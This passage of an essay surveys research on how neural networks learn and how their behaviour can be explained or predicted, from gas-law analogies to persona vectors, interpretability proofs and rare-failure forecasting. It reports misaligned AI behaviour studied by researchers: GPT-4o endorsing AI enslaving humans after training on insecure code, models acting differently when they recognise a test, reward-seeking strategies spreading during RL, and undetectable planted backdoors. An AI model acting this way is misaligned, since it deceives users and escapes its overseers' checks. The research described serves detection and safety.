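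This works only for those three inputs, and only until a neuron starts or stops responding to one of them. Wang and colleagues prove that, for one family of such networks, describing the output exactly for every possible input takes at least two numbers per neuron, or two-thirds as many as the network itself has. Their five averages also work only if each neuron's activation is a fixed multiple of its sum, with one multiple for positive sums and another, possibly zero, for negative sums. Wang and colleagues don't claim that the same averages work for the smoother activation functions found in many language models.

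Other researchers have applied the gas law to training. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, studied networks whose outputs don't change when someone multiplies all the weights by the same positive number. Because each training step uses a random batch of examples, the weights never settle at one point but keep jittering, somewhat as molecules do. Meanwhile weight decay, the training rule that penalises large weights, pulls them towards zero. Sadrtdinov and colleagues let the strength of weight decay stand for the pressure p, and half the sum of the squared weights for the volume V. The temperature T depends on the size of the random jitter. Once training has settled down,

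pV = RT,

where R is (d − 1)/2 for a network with d weights. With a fixed learning rate, the length of the list of weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) is then proportional to the fourth root of the learning rate divided by the weight decay. A learning rate 16 times as large should therefore double the length.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with 43,692 weights, which they trained for a million steps at each of many settings. The length matched the prediction except when the learning rate and weight decay were large. As they acknowledge, this prediction also follows directly from the equations for training, without the comparison with a gas. A second, more informative test uses entropy, which here measures how widely the weights fluctuate. Thermodynamics relates entropy to pressure, volume and temperature. The theory predicts that the effect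 of the learning rate on entropy, minus the effect of weight decay, equals (d − 1)/2 when both effects are measured on a logarithmic scale. The measurements agreed to within about 3%.

However, the jitter also varied with the training settings, although the theory assumes that it doesn't. Sadrtdinov and colleagues also couldn't test two further predictions on the classifier, because nobody has a formula for the quantity that plays the role of energy in a real network. The theory covers plain training with random batches, but not more elaborate methods such as Adam, which work better for language models.

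### Typical networks and particular ones

Simon and colleagues call learning mechanics the physics of deep learning, mechanistic interpretability its biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals its psychology. They place psychology furthest from physics, which raises the question of whether a law about typical networks can explain anything about a particular one.

A law about averages can sometimes explain a single case. The gas law explains why the lid came off a particular jar, because any jar of gas behaves almost exactly like the average one. Similarly, the limit of 0.14 random memories per neuron explains why a particular Hopfield network with 1,000 neurons fails to recall 300 random memories.

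Suppose a network of 1,000 neurons holds 20 memories, two of which differ in only 100 neurons. If the memories were random, recall would be almost perfect at 0.02 memories per neuron. But these two have an overlap of 0.8, so when the network is in the state of the first memory, the second pulls those 100 neurons the wrong way with a strength of 0.8. This cuts the margin for error from 1 to 0.2. Interference from the other 18 memories then flips about one in fifteen of the 100 neurons at the first update, whereas with random memories it would flip practically none. Yampolskaya and Mehta note that the classic network generally works poorly when its memories are correlated. To explain why this network confuses two memories, we need to know which memories it holds.

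The answers to most questions about chatbots, such as why a model gives in to a confident user or writes harmful advice, depend on what that particular model has learned. A law that averages over what different networks have learned can't answer these questions.

### Measuring a trait

Researchers in the second programme therefore look for collective quantities in one trained model at a time. They usually take a layer's average activations on replies that show a trait and subtract its average activations on replies that don't, as Kelkar and colleagues did for sycophancy. The result, called a direction, is a list with one number per activation.

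Suppose a layer had only three activations. If they average (5, 1, −1) on dishonest replies and (2, 1, 0) on honest ones, the direction for dishonesty is the difference, (3, 0, −1). To measure a new reply, the researcher multiplies each of its activations by the matching number in the direction and adds up the products. The average honest reply scores 6 and the average dishonest one 16. A reply with activations (4, 2, 0) scores 12, which is 60% of the way from honest to dishonest.

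Apart from the division by N, this score has the same formula as the overlap in a Hopfield network, with the direction in place of the stored memory. The update rule in a Hopfield network guarantees that the overlaps determine what happens next, but researchers need experiments to find out whether the score in a language model has any influence.

In 2023 Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues named this line of work representation engineering. They told a model to make true statements while pretending to be honest or dishonest, then extracted the main pattern in the differences between paired activations. They used such patterns to detect dishonesty and to steer models away from it. Hendrycks and Hiscott present representation engineering as the top-down alternative to studying circuits, and report that it has since helped make models forget dangerous knowledge and resist attempts to bypass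 their safeguards. Hendrycks helped develop the approach he is recommending, so independent tests are better evidence of its value than his recommendation.

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues automated the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A Claude model used the name and description of a trait to write forty questions and five pairs of opposing instructions, such as to be malicious or to be kind. Two open models with seven or eight billion weights answered half of the questions under both kinds of instruction, and another model scored each reply for the trait from 0 to 100. The team then subtracted the average activations for replies without the trait from the average for replies with it. This gave vectors for malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up.

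The researchers used the other questions as a test, varying the instructions and measuring the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the reply began. The score along the vector correlated with how strongly the reply showed the trait, at 0.75 to 0.83. Most of this correlation came from differences between types of instruction, and the score predicted less well which replies would show the trait under similar instructions.

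The researchers also trained the models further on various datasets, some with deliberately bad answers. The distance a model moved along a vector during training correlated with how strongly it then showed the trait, with coefficients of 0.76 to 0.97. Subtracting the vector afterwards reduced the trait but could also damage the model's general abilities. Adding the vector during training did less damage. This can limit the trait because the researchers supply the malicious pattern themselves, so the weights need to change less to produce it.

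### From bad code to bad character

Further training can change a model's character in ways that nobody intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original model never did. Training on the same code had no such effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

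Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations using a few features from a large dictionary. They compared the features before and after the harmful training, then steered the model with those whose activation had increased most. The strongest effect came from one they called the toxic persona feature. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model made them less common. In ordinary text, the feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Further training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour.

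*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a general explanation. To predict text written by and about many different people, a language model has to learn to simulate many characters, or personas. Training it to be a chatbot then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

The reasoning resembles Bayes' rule. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model starts with 99% of its weight on a careful Assistant and 1% on a malicious one. The careful one would write insecure code unasked 0.1% of the time, and the malicious one 50% of the time. One example of unrequested insecure code multiplies the careful Assistant's weight by 0.001 and the malicious one's by 0.5, which leaves the malicious one with about 83% of the total. If the user asked for insecure code, both would probably have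 written it, so the example changes almost nothing. Real training adjusts the weights far more gradually, but Betley and colleagues found this pattern. Developers now exploit it by rewriting training prompts to ask for the unwanted behaviour, a technique called inoculation prompting.

Marks and colleagues cite other results consistent with this view. After training on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German", a model answered in German when told to be Pangolin, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies", as a human author would. The internal evidence is that features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm are active on text in which people show those traits, and adding them to the Assistant's activations induces the same behaviour.

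The persona selection model predicts the direction of a change better than its size. Once a result is known, it is often possible to think of a character that fits it, and Marks and colleagues admit that it is often hard to judge whether a given behaviour supports their model. They are also unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant accounts for. On one view, the underlying network only simulates the character. On another, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant to serve them, in which case the model would leave out those goals.

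Models probably don't get all their traits from characters learned from text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mathematical framework for how traits spread during this training. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, training on more varied tasks favours strategies that work across many of them, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

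Training on many tasks might favour general habits over task-specific tricks because it can strengthen the general habits more often. If 1,000 training steps all use one task, they can strengthen a trick specific to that task 1,000 times. If the steps are spread evenly over 100 tasks, they can strengthen each specific trick only ten times, but they can still strengthen a habit that helps with every task 1,000 times. A law relating the variety of training tasks to the generality of what a model learns would connect the two programmes, because it would use facts about training to predict what sort of trait to look for in a trained model.

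### Words a model is ready to say

Finding a direction for a trait requires somebody to think of the trait first. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) developed a method without this requirement, based on the global workspace theory from neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain does most of its processing in separate specialised systems, and a thought becomes conscious, in the sense that a person can report it and reason with it, when it enters a shared store that many of these systems can read. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something with the same function in language models and took no position on whether models have experiences.

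Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures what the activations at a middle layer make the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. A small change to one activation slightly changes the activations of the last layer, which in turn change the score of every token. Suppose raising one activation by 0.1 raises the score for "Texas" by 0.3 in one text and by 0.1 in another. The average effect is 2 per unit. The researchers calculated such averages for all the activations in a layer, over the later positions in 1,000 texts. To interpret new activations, they multiply the activations by these averages and apply the model's own final step, which produces a ranked list of words.

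An older method, the logit lens, applies the final step directly to a middle layer, as if every layer represented words in the same way. The Jacobian lens corrects for changes in representation between layers. It also averages across texts, because the effect in a single text mixes the words the model is generally disposed to produce with how it is using a concept at that moment.

When asked to count to five and introspect deeply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 only counted. But as it counted, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", along with words like "thoughts" and "consciousness". The readings are mostly meaningless in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they show the next word of the output instead.

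Lens readings matter because the patterns they pick out affect the model's output. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed these patterns, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes a similar intervention that left automatic language processing intact but stopped the model from reporting "Spanish" or reasoning with it. The model apparently has two routes for using the same fact, only one of which passes through the workspace.

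If a model reasons using words that it might later say, then changing what it would say should change how it reasons. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by training a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved in uninterrupted conversations, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the lens during these conversations, and deleting the corresponding patterns removed most of the improvement. If the training had worked for some other reason, the deletions should not have had this effect.

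The lens finds only concepts that fit into a single token, unless researchers extend it. Researchers also have to choose, somewhat arbitrarily, how many patterns may be active at once. Evidence from other models is mixed. One of the outside commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open model, while *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failure on a much older and smaller one. A workspace may develop only in larger models, or the method may need adjusting for each model.

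### Where a trait is and how it works

Mechanists object that a direction shows where a model represents a trait but not how the trait arises or acts. A persona vector is the difference between two averages, which can be computed whatever caused it. The vector doesn't identify the weights that produce the activation pattern in response to a given prompt, or the heads and neurons that turn the pattern into a harmful answer. Similarly, the persona selection model explains the effects of training on insecure code by the sort of character who would write such code, not by how the weights change.

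Supporters can answer that the gas law explains why a lid comes off without tracking individual collisions. Training a model on insecure code changes its answers on many other subjects, and a complete list of the altered weights would not explain why until somebody recognised what the changes had in common. "A malicious character" is a candidate for that common factor. Collective quantities have also supported useful forecasts. Runjin Chen and colleagues could estimate from their vectors, before any training, which datasets would make a model more malicious or sycophantic, and nobody has derived such forecasts from circuits.

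This answers only part of the objection. Physicists can derive the gas law from the motion of molecules, and the update rule of a Hopfield network shows why its neurons respond only to the overlaps, but nobody has a comparable derivation for malice in a language model. Until someone finds one, only experiments can show whether the model's replies depend on the score along a direction or on something else that usually accompanies it.

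The objection applies less to the Jacobian lens, because its patterns come from measured effects on the output, not from comparing replies. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the model's weights, in both earlier and later layers, connect more broadly with these patterns than with others. This finding about mechanism begins to explain how one concept could influence many kinds of answer.

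## How far behaviour can be tabulated

Anyone with a complete record of a model's answers could predict its behaviour without using circuits or collective concepts. How much of this record researchers can compile depends on the number of possible prompts.

### Counting the prompts

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000² possible prompts of two tokens and 100,000⁵⁰, or 10²⁵⁰, possible prompts of fifty tokens (about three lines of text). The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could store a table of a network's answers to every fifty-token prompt, even if each atom could hold a trillion answers.

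Almost all of these prompts are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to tabulate. The formula for a language model's loss gives a rough count. Its minimum is about 1.817, which means that even a perfect predictor would face the equivalent of e^1.817, or roughly six, equally likely tokens at each step. Fifty choices among six tokens give around 10³⁹ ordinary texts, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need more than 10²² years to try them all. Each entry in the table would also have to hold a probability for every possible reply, because the program picks tokens partly by chance.

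A complete table is possible only for very small networks. The network that adds modulo 113 has 12,769 possible inputs, and a laptop can run all of them in moments.

### What clean tests rule out

Developers of large models have to test a sample. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of queries, and a tester draws n queries at random from the ones people send. Each query passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e^(−np), which equals 5% when np = −ln 0.05, or about 3. If the failure rate were above 3/n, the tester would have more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A tester who sees none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n.

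A million tests without a failure put the failure rate below three in a million. A service that answers a billion queries a day could still fail up to 3,000 times a day. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't show that. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take three billion tests without a failure, as many queries as the service answers in three days.

This reasoning also assumes that the tester recognises every failure. If half of them go unnoticed, the limit doubles to 6/n.

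The tests must also resemble actual use, however many of them there are. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for any limit of 2 or more, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 up to that limit have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). This is true for every limit up to 906,150,256 and false for the next one, so testing hundreds of millions of smaller limits would not have revealed the failure. Similarly, results on short prompts may be a poor guide to behaviour in long conversations, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

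### Letting one test stand for many

A behaviourist can reply that nobody needs to try every prompt if the model's behaviour follows regularities. If switching rates depend on how sure the user sounds, testing a few wordings is enough to predict the rates for thousands. Demand scales also use results on one set of questions to predict results on another. On this view, regularities in behaviour could cover all 10²⁵⁰ prompts, just as a law of gravity covers every falling object.

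The reply assumes that a network will respond to untried prompts as it does to tried ones with the same description. We can reasonably expect some regularity, because even a network with a trillion weights has far fewer weights than there are possible prompts. It can't store a separate answer for each prompt, so it has to use the same computations for many of them. But people may not be able to find the regularity. The outputs of an encryption program only a few hundred lines long can look random to anyone without the key. Regularities can also have exceptions in unexpected places, like the one spatial question that most models failed.

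The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation that tries to predict networks' behaviour from their weights, objects to the assumption itself. Its 2025 essay *Competing with sampling* points out that sampling shows there is some reason for a network's average output, but not what the reason is. If a program outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, someone who relies on sampling will estimate that it nearly always outputs 1. ARC wants a method that draws this conclusion only after finding something in the program's structure that produces the 1s.

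This standard is too strict for ordinary purposes, because random samples are representative with high probability, whatever the program's structure. The standard makes more sense for failures too rare to appear in the sample.

### Forecasting failures that testers haven't seen

Testers can learn more from each query by measuring how likely it is to produce a failure, even when none occurs. If a query gets a harmful reply once in 1,000 attempts, a single test will almost certainly make it look safe. But across 1,000 such queries, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

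In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities to forecast the probability for the worst query in a much larger set. They relied on a result from the statistics of extremes, which engineers also use to estimate the height of once-in-a-century floods. If the result applies, the logarithm of the worst query's probability shrinks towards zero by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. In practice, they fitted a line, on a suitable scale, to the ten highest probabilities in their sample.

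They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A Claude model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. For each query, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful reply, which takes a single pass through the model. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

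The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was still about a factor of 50, presumably because some forecasts missed badly. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries' scores instead of a line to the highest ones, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

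A second forecast estimated how often queries would have more than a given chance of eliciting a key word from the harmful reply, when the sample contained too few such queries for the method to measure their frequency directly. The forecast was off by a factor of about six on average, compared with more than a thousand for the simpler method. Even with a sixfold error, a developer can still tell whether to expect such a query within days or within decades.

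Measuring the chance of one exact reply misses other wordings that would be just as harmful. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for the key word anywhere in them. They kept only substances for which no query in a sample of 100 succeeded more than half the time. Their forecasts of when some query in a larger set would exceed that rate were right 75% of the time.

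These results clearly improve on the 3/n limit, which doesn't depend on how close the model came to failing. But the larger sets were at most a thousand times the size of the samples, whereas deployed models answer billions of queries a day. The samples and the larger sets also came from the same source, while people who want harmful instructions try another approach when one fails.

The method also works only if some queries come closer to failure than others. A model that misbehaves only when it reads a long secret password might give no hint of this on any other prompt. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant behaviour that no feasible amount of querying will find and that, for some kinds of training, inspecting the weights won't reveal either.

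### Shorter proofs from a known mechanism

In a small enough network, researchers can compare a complete table with a mechanistic explanation of the same behaviour. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) by proving how accurate a network is. They trained 151 networks to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has one attention head and no neurons, and gives the right answer for about 99.9% of inputs.

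The most direct way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ inputs, nearly 17 million, and count the correct answers. A table of the network's scores for all 64 possible answers to each input would contain about a billion numbers. The network has only 8,320 weights, so the table would be more than 100,000 times as large.

The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and copies whatever it attends to into the output. On the input 49, 49, 50, 49, the 50 gets about 53% of the attention and the three 49s share the rest, so 50 still outweighs 49 in the output. With wider gaps, almost all the attention goes to the largest number.

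This means most inputs don't need to be checked. With the input 7, 12, 50, 31, the network gives its answer at the position of the last number, so that number matters separately. The 7 and the 12 can affect the output only through the weighted average that the head computes, and a mixture of the two can't cause a larger error than the worse of them alone. So if the network is right on the simpler inputs 7, 7, 50, 31 and 12, 12, 50, 31, it must also be right on the original. The researchers therefore had to check only combinations of three numbers: the largest, the last and one other.

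A still shorter proof checks only pairs. Because the head's bias towards large numbers hardly depends on the last number, the proof can group all small enough numbers together and assume the worst about them. It also has to assume the most harmful value for everything else the explanation leaves out, whereas a deletion experiment would use an average value.

A proof that assumes the worst separately for each part can put the worst case far below what the network can actually produce. Suppose two parts of a network contribute +5 and −5 to the right answer's score on one input, and −5 and +5 on another. The total is zero both times, but adding each part's worst case gives −10. Gross and colleagues avoided much of this error by working out which inputs each part mainly depends on and combining the parts before looking for the worst case. The figures below are averages over the 151 networks.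 The last column gives how many numbers one would still need to describe the network's behaviour if the explanation were correct.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Check triples | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Check pairs, combining parts first | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
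| Check pairs, without combining | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

Checking triples instead of running every input cuts the work about four-million-fold and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The saving would be greater for longer inputs. Lengthening the input from four numbers to eight would multiply the work of running every input by more than 30 million, but the work of checking triples by only about four.

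Going further, to pairs, saves much less work and loses a quarter of the guarantee. The network is just as accurate as before, so this drop in the guarantee measures how much the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was generally higher for networks whose attention more closely followed the simple "larger numbers get more" pattern. An explanation that merely sounds plausible would not shorten a proof, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs as a general test of mechanistic explanations because they reward both accuracy and simplicity.

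The method has a serious problem with larger networks. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the head's tables of weights separately, each simplification introduced only a small error. But they could not show that the errors did not reinforce one another, and the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing. In a network with a hundred layers, errors have many more chances to build up. If they don't build up, there may be no short explanation why, just as there is none for why a particular series of coin tosses came out roughly even.

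### Estimating from the weights

Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates of what typically happens instead of guarantees about the worst case. ARC, which has taken this approach, gives the example of a failure that occurs only when three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If examining the network shows that the conditions are independent, the failure has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring each condition separately takes a few million samples, whereas waiting to see the failure itself would take around 10¹⁸. This estimate depends on the conditions being independent, however. If they always occurred together, the failure would be a trillion times more likely.

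Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, compared the two approaches with equal compute. They estimated the average output of networks with random weights over random inputs, without running the networks.

The calculation is easy for one neuron. Suppose it computes 3x + 4y and replaces negative sums with zero. The inputs x and y are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sum follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²), or 5, so the average activation is exactly 5/√(2π), about 1.995. Estimating that average to within about 0.01 by sampling would take about 85,000 runs.

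In later layers the sums follow a bell curve only approximately, and the neurons are correlated because they share inputs. Wu and colleagues therefore pass a description of the activations from layer to layer. The simplest description contains averages and overall variation. More detailed ones add the correlations between pairs of neurons, and further terms account for departures from the bell curve. More terms usually give a better estimate but require more computation.

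For networks with 256 neurons in each layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also prove that, for one class of networks with a fixed number of layers, the advantage at high accuracy grows in proportion to the width. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the methods often take longer to run than sampling because the code is not optimised.

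Calculating from the weights has the greatest advantage over sampling when events are rare. The researchers changed the last layer to output 1 if a sum exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output was the probability of exceeding 3. They then allowed both methods about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. If all those runs gave 0, the 3/n rule would put the probability below about one in 1,900. The calculation from the weights had a typical error of under 30% for probabilities near one in 570,000, where a sample of that size would almost always miss the event.

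The method works so well on these networks because they are untrained. Their random weights keep the activations close to a bell curve, so a few corrections are enough. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains that training can make particular complicated departures from the bell curve important, and that the method would need to be given the ones to follow. ARC reported substantial progress in 2025 on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the last set of weights. But in June 2026 one of its researchers wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate. The essay adds that continued failure on simple examples would be a very bad sign.

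The 2025 talk *Low probability estimation* offers some evidence from trained networks. It reports that methods which use a model's internals beat plain sampling. The best estimates came from importance sampling, a better way of choosing tests, which outperformed extrapolating from the activations. Importance sampling tries inputs that are more likely to produce the rare event, then corrects for having chosen them.

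ARC conjectures that, for any kind of network, a method based on structure can estimate behaviour at least as accurately as sampling, using the same amount of computation, if it is given a suitable explanation of the network. If this is right, behaviour could in principle be predicted from mechanisms at least as well as from tests. But the explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, since its purpose is to help a computer make an estimate.

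ARC also accepts that somebody could scramble a network's weights so thoroughly that no later inspection would reveal its structure. Even a perfect method for reading weights might therefore need a record of how training produced them. For this reason, ARC hopes to follow the structure as training creates it.

### A machine that converses from a table

Compact proofs and ARC's estimates use mechanisms to work out behaviour that would take too long to record. The philosopher Ned Block removed that limit in a thought experiment in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. The machine stores them all. When someone types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the second line. When the person answers, it finds the conversations that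 begin with those three lines, and so on.

Such a machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block held that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun beforehand. Block compared the machine to a person who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games would be brilliant, but they would be no evidence that the person could play chess. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, so two systems could behave identically in every possible situation even if only one was intelligent.

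Block knew that nobody could build the machine. He roughly estimated that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. Storing only one reply to each thing the person might say would still leave 10⁷⁵⁰ branches if each side takes fifty turns. But he said the machine only has to be conceivable, because he was arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and a conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

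Some critics think that intelligence requires avoiding this explosion of possibilities, which would exclude the machine. Block replied that they had conceded his point by judging the machine on its internal processing. *Behaviorism and psychologism* defends behaviourism differently, arguing that the machine's fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. For example, the machine can't discuss anything that happened after the programmers finished. Block had considered this and thought it irrelevant, because a castaway who has heard no news for 25 years is still intelligent.

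Block's argument is about intelligence, but his machine also helps to show what a table can explain. Suppose a researcher had the complete table for a language model, with the exact probability of every reply to every prompt. The researcher could look up how the model would have responded to any other prompt, and could search the table for regularities without worrying about unrepresentative tests.

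The table would not show what happens when somebody changes the model's activations, because no prompt makes the kind of change that turned "Austin" into "Sacramento". It also would not predict the effects of further training. Two models with identical tables could learn at different rates, like the network with weights of 1 and 1 and the one with weights of 2 and ½, and behave differently after another day of training.

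The table would also leave some doubt about how the model reaches its answers, though less than Block's machine suggests. A model that had memorised common products but couldn't multiply would probably fail on less familiar ones, and the complete table would include those failures. Block's machine avoids such failures only because its programmers stored an answer to every variation. A real network can't store that much, so correct answers to new questions are evidence that it computes at least some of its answers, though they don't show which computation it uses.

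## Whether large networks divide into readable parts

To find out which computation a model uses, researchers have to describe its parts in terms a person can follow. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in their essay for AI Frontiers that a large model probably cannot be described this way.

### The argument from compression

The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes. A person can keep about a paragraph in mind, less than a kilobyte, so an explanation of the whole model that they could grasp would have to be around a billion times smaller than the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott reason that if an explanation that short could capture what the model does, a far smaller model could probably do the same work. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in an image, somebody would have solved the problem long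 ago.

A short account can still describe a model's main patterns, but it has to leave out exceptions. Hendrycks and Hiscott think much of a model's complexity serves to handle cases that no simple rule gets right. Risks often arise in those cases, so a short account would fail where safety most depends on it.

The argument holds for small networks. The network that adds modulo 113 has a short explanation, and one line of ordinary code can replace it. But the argument is about whole models, while most questions are about one behaviour. A few sentences can explain why Claude completed the Dallas prompt with "Austin", though they explain almost nothing else about Claude. The argument is therefore strongest against sweeping claims, such as that a model will never deceive anyone.

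*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) compares tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well. With 100 options at each of 800 moves, there are 10¹⁶⁰⁰ possible games, and a rule that excluded half of them would hardly help. However many rules a player learns, the remaining ones still matter.

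Lillicrap and Kording trace this kind of complexity to the world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, and that children and clowns often hold them. No general principle implies these facts, so a network that uses them has to store them. They recommend instead explaining the objective, architecture and learning rule that developers write down. These fit into a few pages of code, and someone who understands them can build other systems. Lillicrap and Kording accept that nobody can summarise the training data in the same way.

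Like the laws of learning, an explanation based on architecture covers what similarly trained networks have in common. It can't explain why GPT-4o's character changed after training on insecure code, because the architecture stayed the same.

Lillicrap and Kording also doubt that a few collective quantities could replace the details, as temperature and pressure do for a gas. The atoms of a gas soon lose traces of past events, while a brain cell may carry traces going back to the animal's birth. They argue that if the environment has no compact description, a compact model of the brain can't perform as the brain does. This rules out a complete substitute for the details, but a collective quantity doesn't have to replace them all to explain one trait.

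### Long explanations made of short ones

A person can use an explanation without holding all of it in mind at once. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor chip used in early home computers. One of its units adds numbers using a row of one-bit adders. Each adder is made of a few logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. An engineer who wants to know how the chip adds can look up the adder and ignore the rest of the chip.

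A language model would need a much longer manual. The largest of Google's Gemma 3 models has about 1.3 million neurons, so describing each in twenty words would take about 27 million words, or about 300 novels. Nobody would read all of it, but a program could search it, and exceptions could have their own entries. The manual would be useful if most parts have short, accurate descriptions and answering a question takes only a few of them. Neither condition is guaranteed, because nobody designed the parts of a trained network to be understood.

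### Features that overlap

Early studies of image classifiers were discouraging. One neuron in InceptionV1 responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic because they seem to have several unrelated meanings. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) concluded that individual neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding.

The leading explanation was superposition, in which features overlap because the network has too few neurons to give each feature its own. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied it in very small networks.

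Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example in which two neurons represent five concepts. Suppose each concept is an arrow of length 1 on a plane whose coordinates are the two neurons' activations, and the arrows are spaced 72° apart. To test for a concept, the network multiplies each activation by the matching coordinate of that concept's arrow and adds the two products. If only "dog" is present, the test for "dog" gives 1, the tests for its two neighbours give 0.31, and the other two give −0.81, so a threshold of 0.5 picks out the right concept.

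The tests can fail when two concepts are present at once. Suppose "apple" lies between "dog" and "heart". With both "dog" and "heart" active, the test for each gives 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the test for "apple" gives 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. The network would detect an apple and miss the dog and the heart.

Superposition works best for features that rarely occur together. In their small networks, Elhage and colleagues found that rarer features led to more superposition. More dimensions also help, because random directions then overlap less. In a list of 4,096 activations, two random directions typically overlap by 1/√4,096, or about 0.016.

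However, a neuron can respond to several features without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reserves the term for networks that represent more features than their activations have dimensions. For example, two neurons might represent only two features, one by firing with the same sign and the other by firing with opposite signs. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

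### Sparse autoencoders and simpler rivals

If features overlap, researchers have to separate them before they can study them. Sparse autoencoders, such as the one that picked out the toxic persona feature, are meant to do this. They rewrite a layer's activations, x, using features from a dictionary. Each feature i has a direction, dᵢ, and a strength, fᵢ, which is never negative. The reconstruction is

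x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c,

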